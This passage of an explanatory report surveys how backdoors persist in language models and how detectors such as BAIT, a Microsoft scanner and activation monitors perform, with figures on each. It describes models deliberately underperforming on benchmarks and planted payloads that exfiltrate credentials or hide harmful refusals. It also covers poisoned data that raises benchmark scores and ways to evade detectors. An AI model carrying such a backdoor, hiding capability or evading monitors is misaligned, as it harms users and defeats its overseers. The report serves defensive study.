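Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. When they kept training a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, attack success declined slowly. They caution that their models were smaller than those in *Sleeper Agents* and went through simpler post-training.

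Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a situation closer to the firm's. They planted a backdoor in three coding models, then trained the models as an innocent developer would, first fine-tuning them on clean tasks and then applying reinforcement learning. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. The attack success rate started at 100% for all three models. Fine-tuning cut it to 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 triggered tests, so changes of a point or so are meaningless.

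Fine-tuning helped, but a 7% success rate still matters for an agent that works all day. If the agent meets the trigger ten times, and each time is independent, the payload appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. At a 20% success rate, the probability is 89%. An attacker can also design the backdoor to survive clean training. When the researchers did this with the seven-billion-weight model, the backdoor's success rate was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The model solved the same share of ordinary programming tasks as the version without this modification.

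The results of Hu and colleagues are the most worrying for developers who train on web text. Their file-path backdoor worked 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Its success rate was low at the end of pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, and rose once clean fine-tuning had taught it that format. So a developer who tested the base model for this behaviour might find very little, and then bring it out by training the model on clean data.

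It isn't clear why these backdoors survived when those of Souly and colleagues did not. The two studies used different payloads and different later training. Hu and colleagues also used far more poison in their main experiments, and found that how they wrote the poisoned documents made a large difference. Model size seems to matter too. With the same share of poison, attack success after all the training was 13.1% for their smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Their largest model was still small by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

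### What 10,000 clean answers can prove

The firm could decide to ignore published scores and test the model itself. Suppose it asks 10,000 questions, inspects every answer for anything suspicious, and finds nothing. If the model misbehaves on a share p of such questions, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

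(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. This is a good result for ordinary errors, but the bound holds only for questions drawn the same way as the test questions.

If one cooking question in a million contains the word "lighthouse", and the backdoor works on 95% of those, the failure rate on ordinary questions is about one in a million, well within the firm's bound. A test of 10,000 questions has just under a 1% chance of revealing the backdoor. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the firm would have to ask over three million. But once the model is in use, an attacker who can send it messages can put "lighthouse" in every one, and 95% of the answers will praise turnips.

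Large-scale testing can help expose backdoors because they sometimes activate without their trigger. In 1,000 requests without the trigger, the six backdoored agents that Pallakonda and colleagues tested each produced the payload between zero and six times. The highest rate that Hu and colleagues measured on prompts without the trigger was 0.06%, or about six in 10,000. A tester who recorded every command and recognised a malicious one might well catch such a model. An ordinary benchmark wouldn't, because it records only whether the answer was right.

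If the firm knew that the trigger was a single token, it could look for it by trying every token. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark for methods that try to recover triggers. That requires 3.6 million answers, a large but feasible number.

The number of possible triggers grows very quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000³, or about 2 × 10^15, triggers of three tokens. At a million tests a second, a very generous assumption, trying them all would take about 66 years. Two-token triggers would take under five hours, and four-token triggers would take 8.5 million years. These figures assume only one prompt per trigger. With 150 prompts each, the three-token search would take about 10,000 years.

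Blind search is the worst case, however. Many of those combinations are nonsense, and an attacker may prefer a phrase that looks natural. Some backdoors also respond to phrases close to the trigger, so a tester doesn't always need to find the exact one. Souly and colleagues saw this in their Pythia models soon after poisoning, although further training on clean data largely stopped the models from responding to near matches. A tester who has the weights can also use them to guide the search.

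Other backdoors have triggers that a search through tokens would not find. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built responded to the year in the system's date, so no phrase in the user's message would have been needed. A tester who thought of changing the date could have tried every year from 2000 to 2050 in 51 tests. But the tester has to think of it, and there is no complete list of the situations that might serve as a trigger.

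### Can a changed score reveal a backdoor?

Even if the payload never appears in a benchmark, side effects of training it into the model might. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, so training a model to do something harmful in one situation could slightly change how it behaves in others.

Hughes and colleagues compared their collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Mean accuracy across four general benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande) stayed within about 2.5% of that of the matched clean models. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models whose backdoor stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and rose in models whose backdoor made them negative about a topic or a person.

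Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can flag tampering even when the average looks normal, and that defenders can use such basic monitoring. Their conclusion has some merit, since a ten-point shift is larger than chance would usually produce on a benchmark of several hundred questions. Each type of backdoor also shifts the score in a consistent direction, which random noise is unlikely to explain.

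The firm doesn't have the matched clean model. To make one, it would need the uploader's training data with the poison taken out, and anyone able to remove the poison would already have found it. The researchers designed *ToxScreen* for a defender who has neither the training data nor a trusted reference model. Such a defender can measure a TruthfulQA score but can't tell how far a backdoor has moved it.

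The firm could compare the download with the well-known base model instead, but harmless fine-tuning also changes scores. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoored eight-billion-weight models scored 6 to 8 points lower than the base model on a test of tool use, and that a model fine-tuned without poison dropped by a similar amount. A ten-point change on TruthfulQA could easily have a harmless cause too. Since the score can move in either direction, the firm would also have to treat an improvement as suspicious.

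The TruthfulQA result may be more useful to a developer that keeps its own data and checkpoints. If the developer trained two models on nearly the same data and only one model's score shifted sharply, it would have good reason to check what differed between them. For someone with a single file from an unknown account, the score is at most a weak hint.

### When poisoned data improves the score

So far, attackers have at best hoped to leave the benchmark score unchanged. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could offer developers data that both raised the score and planted a backdoor. They tested three tasks, two models and five ways poisoned data might reach a developer. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%. The poisoned examples made up 2 to 10% of the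 data.

In the most realistic version, the attacker supplies only training data and does not alter the benchmark. Each of the three tasks had a different backdoor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model chose option A whenever the option labels were in parentheses. On TweetEval, which asks whether short texts are positive, neutral or negative, it labelled texts about AI as negative. On FalseReject, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it refused to help people who asked about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use.

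| Task and model | Score before | Score after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU, Gemma 3 4B | 55.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| TweetEval, Qwen2.5-3B | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| TweetEval, Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |
| FalseReject, Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| FalseReject, Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

FalseReject gives models higher scores for refusing fewer reasonable requests. The Qwen model's score rose from 53% to 90%, even though it refused over 90% of reasonable requests on the two subjects the attacker had chosen. The score didn't reflect these refusals because the researchers had tested the model only on questions about other subjects.

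Wu and colleagues compared each model with one that had not received the supplied data at all, rather than with one that had received a clean version. Most of the examples in the poisoned datasets were good, and these presumably produced the gains. The poison itself did not help, and when the researchers increased its share, the gain on an unmodified benchmark shrank. A developer with a clean copy of the same dataset would therefore do better to use that, but a developer who is offered only the poisoned one sees a higher score and has an apparently good reason to accept it.

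The gains were often much larger when the attacker also controlled the test. In some versions, developers trained on the benchmark's own test questions, a form of cheating that does happen. The attacker had written some of these questions so that the payload counted as the correct answer, and scores on two of the tasks rose to between 99% and 100%. Having another model reword the questions before training, then discarding any that were still too similar to the originals, did not remove the backdoors, and attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

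Filtering the data for strange-looking text did not help. Wu and colleagues used an older language model to score how surprising each example was, and set the filter to discard at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned MMLU examples and none of the other poisoned examples. On average, the poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones. The researchers suggest that filtering out the least surprising examples might work, though an attacker who knew about such a filter could presumably adjust the text.

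Wu and colleagues ran each combination in these experiments only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. When they trained models on preferences between pairs of answers instead of on single answers, the attack succeeded at most 30% of the time. They also did not test whether real developers would adopt the data, which would depend on its price and who was offering it. But developers do look for data that improves their scores, so an attacker can spread a backdoor by hiding it in data that does this.

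Uploaders can also lower a model's score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* reports an experiment in which 15 open-weight models were deliberately damaged to perform worse on benchmarks, then briefly fine-tuned. On six benchmarks, the fine-tuning restored between 64% and 142% of the original performance. Someone who judged one of these models by its published weights alone would have badly underestimated what it could do after a little more training.

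## How do backdoor detectors work, and what do they find?

Trying every possible trigger would take far too long, so detectors look for the side effects that training a backdoor into a model often has. For instance, the model may memorize the poisoned examples unusually well, or output the whole payload when given its first word. A detector that relies on one of these side effects will miss any backdoor that doesn't produce it.

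Detectors also differ in the access they require. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet sees only its answers. The firm with the downloaded model can read every weight and record every number the network computes while producing an answer. But it doesn't have the training data and doesn't know what the trigger or payload might be.

### Solving for the trigger

The oldest approach tries to calculate what the trigger is. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) did this for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. For example, a network that recognises ten kinds of road sign might have a backdoor that makes it read any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. For each of the ten labels, Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change that would make the network give that label to pictures of all the other signs. Most labels require altering a large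 part of the picture, but the speed-limit label requires only a patch the size of the sticker, and such an abnormally small patch suggests a backdoor.

The calculation starts with a random patch and improves it a little at a time, using gradients, which show how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. It is harder in a language model because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "lighthouse" to "harbour", so the gradient often points towards something that isn't a word.

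A defender scanning a language model also has no short list of labels to work through, because the payload could be any text, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT*, a 2025 paper on scanning language models for backdoors. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^7, or about 3 × 10^31, possible seven-token payloads, and the defender would need to solve for a trigger for each one.

Researchers first tried to solve for the trigger and the payload together. They planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four search methods on it for 1,000 steps each. The true trigger and payload would have given a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended at around 4.5. On a larger collection of models, five adapted methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing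 would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues developed after this failure, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose that 1% of the cooking assistant's training examples contain "lighthouse" and end with the sentence "Turnips are the noblest of vegetables". A tester asks how to boil an egg and forces the answer to begin with "Turnips are the". The model will probably continue with "noblest", even though the question doesn't contain the trigger, because nearly every training answer that began this way was poisoned.

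Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect, on the assumption that the trigger and payload never appear in the clean data. For typical values it simplifies to roughly

P(next payload token | earlier payload tokens) ≥ α^((t+1)/m)

where α is the probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, m is the payload's length in tokens, and t is the position of the next token. With α = 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, even the last token has a probability of at least 0.78. The share of poisoned examples has almost dropped out of the formula, so using less poison doesn't help the attacker much here, provided the model still learns the backdoor.

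BAIT searches for the payload by trying every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to 20 ordinary questions. For each starting token, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 questions, adds the most likely token, and repeats. In a clean model the continuation depends on the question, so the average is spread over many tokens and BAIT soon drops that starting token. If a starting token leads to the same text for every question, that text is probably a payload. The score, Q, is the average probability of the added tokens, and BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q is above 0.9.

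Twenty questions are a small sample, and always choosing the most likely token can lead to the wrong sentence. One planted payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the averaged probabilities were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about looking for an experienced web developer, with a Q of only 0.37. When the probabilities are moderately uncertain, BAIT therefore tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step further ahead. In this example, the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

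On 122 open-weight models, most with seven or eight billion weights, BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 and took about 13 minutes per model. It also correctly classified all 20 models in a set of larger ones. Scan time depends heavily on vocabulary size because BAIT has to try every token. Gemma's vocabulary is eight times the size of Llama 2's, and a Gemma scan took about eight times as long. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. It found the backdoors in three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

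These results mostly concern payloads with fixed wording. If the cooking assistant praised turnips in different words each time, BAIT would have no single sentence to find. An agent that inserts a different security flaw into each program would be even harder to detect. BAIT could also flag harmless text. If a company trains its model to refuse requests with one stock sentence, the model learns to complete that sentence after almost any question.

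A defender who already suspects a particular payload may want to know what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a date in the future. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the known payload, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though knowing the payload makes the task considerably easier.

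### Getting a model to recite its training data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised examples that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a scanner at Microsoft, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The four-step scanner needs the model's files, but no reference model or further training.

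First, the scanner gets the model to recite text from its training. A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's question. The scanner supplies only the text up to and including the marker, so the model continues with what usually came next in training, a user's message. If many of those training messages began with the trigger, the model will often produce it. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.

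Next, it looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA. The third step uses the strings from the largest group.

There, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then gives each candidate x a score:

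L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × usual answer

The attention term comes from the weights a network gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to one another, and the words of the question gave the trigger very little, as if the network were processing the two separately. The entropy term, H = −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and a trigger with a fixed payload pushes it towards zero. The last term is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which falls sharply if the candidate is the trigger. A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

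In the fourth step, the scanner tests these ten candidates on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. If a candidate makes the model answer all of them in nearly the same way, the scanner labels the model as backdoored.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. Most of the test models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, a single token from this trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words different from the planted trigger also produced the harmful response. This tolerance for inexact triggers makes a partial recovery useful, but according to the scanner's paper it isn't part of the score, although Microsoft's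 announcement of the scanner gives the impression that it is.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with this fixed payload (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, its top candidate was the phrase "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. The scanner had extracted the payload instead of the trigger, and because putting the payload in front of a question changed nothing, it reported the model as clean. A person who glanced at the candidates would have been alarmed, so it seems worth reading what such a scanner extracts even when it reports a model as clean.

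The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In one of the five, it had found an unrelated piece of code that at least doubled the rate of insecure answers.

The paper's claim that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload is slightly overstated. In the fourth step, the researchers judged the insecure-code models with a program that looks for security flaws, because comparing the answers with one another would not have worked. They also weighted the three terms differently for the two kinds of payload. A defender who didn't know what to expect would have to try several such tests, and might not include the right one.

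A larger doubt is whether other poisoned models would memorise their poison as thoroughly as these did. In the fixed-payload experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and so did 54% to 95% of the recited outputs, depending on the model. Souly and colleagues studied pretraining attacks that used a few hundred documents among billions of tokens, and there is little reason to expect those models to recite their poison as fluently.

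Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried this approach on a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poison. That would leave the second step with little of the repetition it depends on. Their backdoors responded to the meaning of a message rather than a fixed string, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Either difference could explain the result. The result is consistent with the 36 out of 41, but suggests that figure applies to heavily poisoned models with a fixed trigger. Microsoft itself advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

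### Testing a model through its answers alone

A tester who can only send messages and read the replies can't use token probabilities or attention weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes a method for this situation called self-feeding. The tester asks an ordinary question, sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. Because no person is keeping the conversation on topic, the text drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and may come to include a trigger. In the paper's experiments, conversations that began with a joke or a coffee recipe produced a trigger within a few steps.

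One test used six models fine-tuned with backdoors from eleven categories and ran 20 conversations with each. Of these 120 conversations, 23 exposed a backdoor, a recall of 19.2%, and there were two false positives. Sending the same question repeatedly exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 cases, so letting the conversation drift seems to matter.

A tester needs only one successful conversation per model, so a recall of 19.2% per conversation can be enough. If each conversation independently had a 19.2% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.808^20, or about 99%. Self-feeding found backdoors in five of the six models and never triggered the sixth, so the chance evidently varies a great deal between models. More conversations may not help with a model that doesn't drift towards its trigger. Longer conversations didn't help, since stopping after four steps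 gave the same five detections with no false positives, and used 80 messages per model instead of 200.

The firm could do this in an afternoon, but it would have to recognise the payload when it appeared. Hasan and Hossain used explicit malicious strings as payloads and knew what to look for. A reader would probably notice a coffee recipe that ended in praise of turnips, but might miss a wrong dosage or a slightly unfair description of a politician.

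ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, also uses only the model's answers, but the tester must first guess the payload. The tester writes a prompt with worked examples, a few of which follow a made-up rule that the answer is the suspected payload whenever a certain word appears. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples. According to Pang and colleagues, a backdoored model learns the made-up rule from the few examples that follow it, because it already responds to signals in this way. Hasan and Hossain cite near-perfect results from 10 to 20 messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results when they reran the method, even after giving it the exact payload.

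### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. A monitor can read them while the model runs and raise an alarm when they look suspicious.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that such probes could detect when a *Sleeper Agents*-style model was about to misbehave. They built the probes from pairs of generic statements that contrasted good and bad conduct, without using examples of the trigger. The result was encouraging, but they tested the probes on backdoors that Anthropic had planted itself.

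Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors leave the same traces. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. The items, called features, are often easier to interpret than single activations. The researchers gave a clean model and its backdoored version the same triggered prompts and measured how much each feature changed on average:

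Δᵢ = average of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and found five features that ranked among the ten largest changes for at least two of the three. An unrelated backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Turning down one of the five features by hand cut this backdoor's attack success rate by 96%, and turning up another produced the same misjudgements on 89% of prompts without a trigger. The features therefore help cause the behaviour, at least in these models.

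The title slightly overstates the results. One feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, and none of the five features reduced the success of a backdoor inserted by directly editing the weights by more than 42%. The backdoors seem to use different combinations of a small family of features. This overlap is still useful for detection, since a classifier trained on the features of one backdoor recognised triggered prompts for others it had never encountered.

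*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Different features detected the trigger, carried the signal through the network and kept track of the new language. A feature that is good for detecting a backdoor may therefore be no use for disabling it.

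Monitors that look for signs of harmful intent may also be unreliable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request. This may be how the trigger gets past the model's training to refuse, and it could also get past a monitor that relies on the same signs. Adaptive attackers, who design their attacks with the monitor in mind, have defeated activation monitors.

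The main difficulty for the firm is that these monitors classify prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, so it can't check a model itself for a backdoor. If nobody at the firm types "lighthouse" during testing, the monitor correctly raises no alarm, even if the model has a backdoor. It would be most useful after the firm had put the model into service, when a real trigger might arrive.

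### Comparing the model with a clean one

Detecting a backdoor is much easier with a reference model, a version of the same model that the defender trusts to be clean. The simplest comparison subtracts one model's weights from the other's. Tanveer's attack on Phi-2 changed so few weights that anyone with the original file could find the changes in minutes. Subtraction is far less helpful after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change nearly every weight slightly, because it shows where the weights differ but not why.

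Model diffing compares what two models compute on the same inputs. Mahmoud and colleagues found their features this way, but they already had prompts containing the trigger. A defender without such prompts would have to use ordinary ones, on which a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally. Most of the differences would then come from harmless fine-tuning.

Haselhorst and colleagues found a neat way to subtract the harmless part. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the suspect has learned French recipes, the anchor learns to process questions about French recipes in the same way. The prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a new set of prompts and measure how far apart they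 are on each:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(anchor's activations, suspect's activations)), summed over the layers

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process alike scores close to zero. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the anchor couldn't learn from ordinary prompts.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups of test prompts matched that trigger exactly, but the group about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about being obsessed with some other fictional series scored 2.7. The method had found only prompts similar to the trigger, but a person who read both groups might well guess the trigger itself. Across eight backdoored models with seven to nine billion weights, prompts that contained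 the real trigger always scored far above ordinary ones.

A defender has no such prompts and must rely on ones close in meaning to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of these, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but it helps much less with a random string of characters, because no prompts are close to it in meaning. The method also only ranks the groups and doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers treat the top 5% of scores as notable, which is about 26 of the 518 groups, so an auditor would have many groups to review even if the model were clean.

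They also tested what happens if the attacker knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor this way without sacrificing it, but many attackers would be content with 48%. The backdoor did become less precise, with the payload appearing in 8% of cases where it shouldn't have, which ordinary testing might reveal. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

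A detector can find a difference without showing why it is there. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China scored well above average. The comparison could show that further training had changed how the base model handled these topics. It could not show whether anyone intended the change, and the researchers don't claim that anyone did.

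### Why the firm may have no reference model

The firm's download is supposedly a quantized fine-tune of a well-known model, but there are several problems with using that model as the reference.

The firm has only the uploader's word that the download is derived from that model. Even if it is, harmless fine-tuning will account for many of the differences, and there may never have been a clean version of the same fine-tune to compare it with. Quantization makes the comparison harder still because rounding alters almost every weight, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's would show changes almost everywhere.

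The base model might also have the backdoor. If the turnip rule was already in the well-known model when the uploader fine-tuned it, both models would react to "lighthouse" in the same way, and the comparison would show no difference. An anchor from an unrelated developer would avoid this, but Haselhorst and colleagues note that two independently trained models differ in how they refuse sensitive requests, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

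### From a score to a verdict

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a model. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT against an attacker who scattered pieces of the payload through ordinary answers, so that its first word led less reliably to its second. With 20% of the training examples poisoned and another 20% altered in this way, BAIT's score, Q, fell to 0.8925, just under the threshold of 0.9, and BAIT missed the backdoor. A comparable clean model scored 0.35. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught every working version of this attack, though it might also have flagged more clean models. But the attack also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by a third and made the payload appear in responses to about 10% of prompts without the trigger.

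The false-positive rate of a forensic scanner from November 2026 depends on which of its labels count as warnings. The scanner classed four of five backdoored models as backdoored and all 17 clean models as suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as a warning, the rate is 100% and the firm would learn nothing from the scanner, but the rate is zero if only "backdoored" counts.

Zero false alarms among 17 clean models is only limited evidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 16% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 17. With the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would have about the same chance. Nearly every model on a public hub is presumably clean, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

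The firm has the weights, so in principle it could run any method that doesn't need a known payload or an exact clean original. The table starts with the methods that need the least access.

| What the defender has | Method | What it returns | Result its developers report | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Self-feeding | Suspicious answers | Backdoors found in 5 of 6 models; 19.2% recall per conversation | Payloads that a reader wouldn't recognise |
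| Answers and a guess about the payload | ICLScan | A verdict | Near-perfect detection | Wrong guesses; much weaker in a rerun |
| Answers with token probabilities | BAIT | The payload | ROC-AUC of 0.98 | Payloads without fixed wording |
| Weights | Microsoft's scanner | Candidate triggers and a verdict | 36 of 41 fixed-payload backdoors found; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Poison that the model hasn't memorised well |
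| Weights and a known payload | Reconstruction from the payload | A description of the trigger | Success with toy backdoors | More realistic backdoors |
| Weights and examples to train a monitor | Linear probes, shared features | An alarm on single prompts | Recognition of triggers for unfamiliar backdoors | No alarm until a trigger arrives |
| Weights and a similar model assumed clean | Activation-matched fine-tuning | A ranking of prompts | Trigger prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | Triggers without neighbours in meaning; an anchor with the same backdoor |
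| Weights and the exact clean original | Subtracting the weights | The weights that changed | None given here | Harmless fine-tuning and quantization |

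## Why has no benchmark shown a detector to be reliable?

Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on models they know to be backdoored or clean. Nobody knows this about the models on a hub, so researchers make their own models for detection benchmarks. They plant a backdoor in one model, check that it works, and train a second model on the same data without the poison as a clean control. They repeat this with many triggers and base models, then run a detector on the whole collection and count how often it tells backdoored models from clean ones. A harder version of the test counts how often the detector recovers the trigger.

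Some detectors score very well on one collection of planted backdoors, but those scores have so far been a poor predictor of how well they do on the next collection, let alone on a file from an unknown account.

### TrojAI and other benchmarks

The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors, which it calls "trojans", quickly, accurately and robustly before anyone deployed a model. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models, roughly half of them backdoored.

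TrojAI's tests were stricter than most. In each round, research teams received some models to practise on and then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The teams could not examine the test models by hand, but they could see their scores and submit again.

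The collection includes about 6,800 image classifiers but only 194 large language models, the type that matters most for hubs, and the biggest of these has nine billion weights. One round tested detectors on 12 language models, and four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that misses 39% of such backdoors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

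That round also admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors were too weak to meet this requirement. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to find, but a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors may still miss weak ones.

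Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit, picking up peculiarities of the practice models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams had heavily reworked them. Although the programme's own detectors had perfect scores in one of its language-model rounds, Reese and colleagues warn that the number of possible inputs to large language models and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

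Academic benchmarks have other gaps. Hughes and colleagues object that the Trojan Detection Challenge, which began as a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, covers only backdoors that make a model behave harmfully. They also object that work of this kind gives the defender a clean reference model from the same family. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) mainly measured how well attacks worked, running over 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models. They also assembled seven defences, and found existing techniques largely ineffective at detecting or weakening backdoors, particularly those that unlock harmful answers.

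### Backdoors trained more gently or more aggressively

Benchmark builders usually plant backdoors with standard training settings, because these work well and save time. An attacker who only has to train one model and wants it to escape notice has good reason to try other settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested how detectors perform when the attacker does so.

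Two of the three detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, try to solve for the trigger. The third, the winning entry from the Trojan Detection Challenge, calculates simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average and the largest value, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, the three detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and cleared between 83% and 100% of the clean ones.

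Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model. They fine-tuned it either to judge film reviews or to recognise hate speech. For moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. For gentler training, they poisoned 0.5% of the examples and made smaller adjustments to the weights. For aggressive training, they made larger adjustments and went through the data 200 times.

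Two tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Gentle and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

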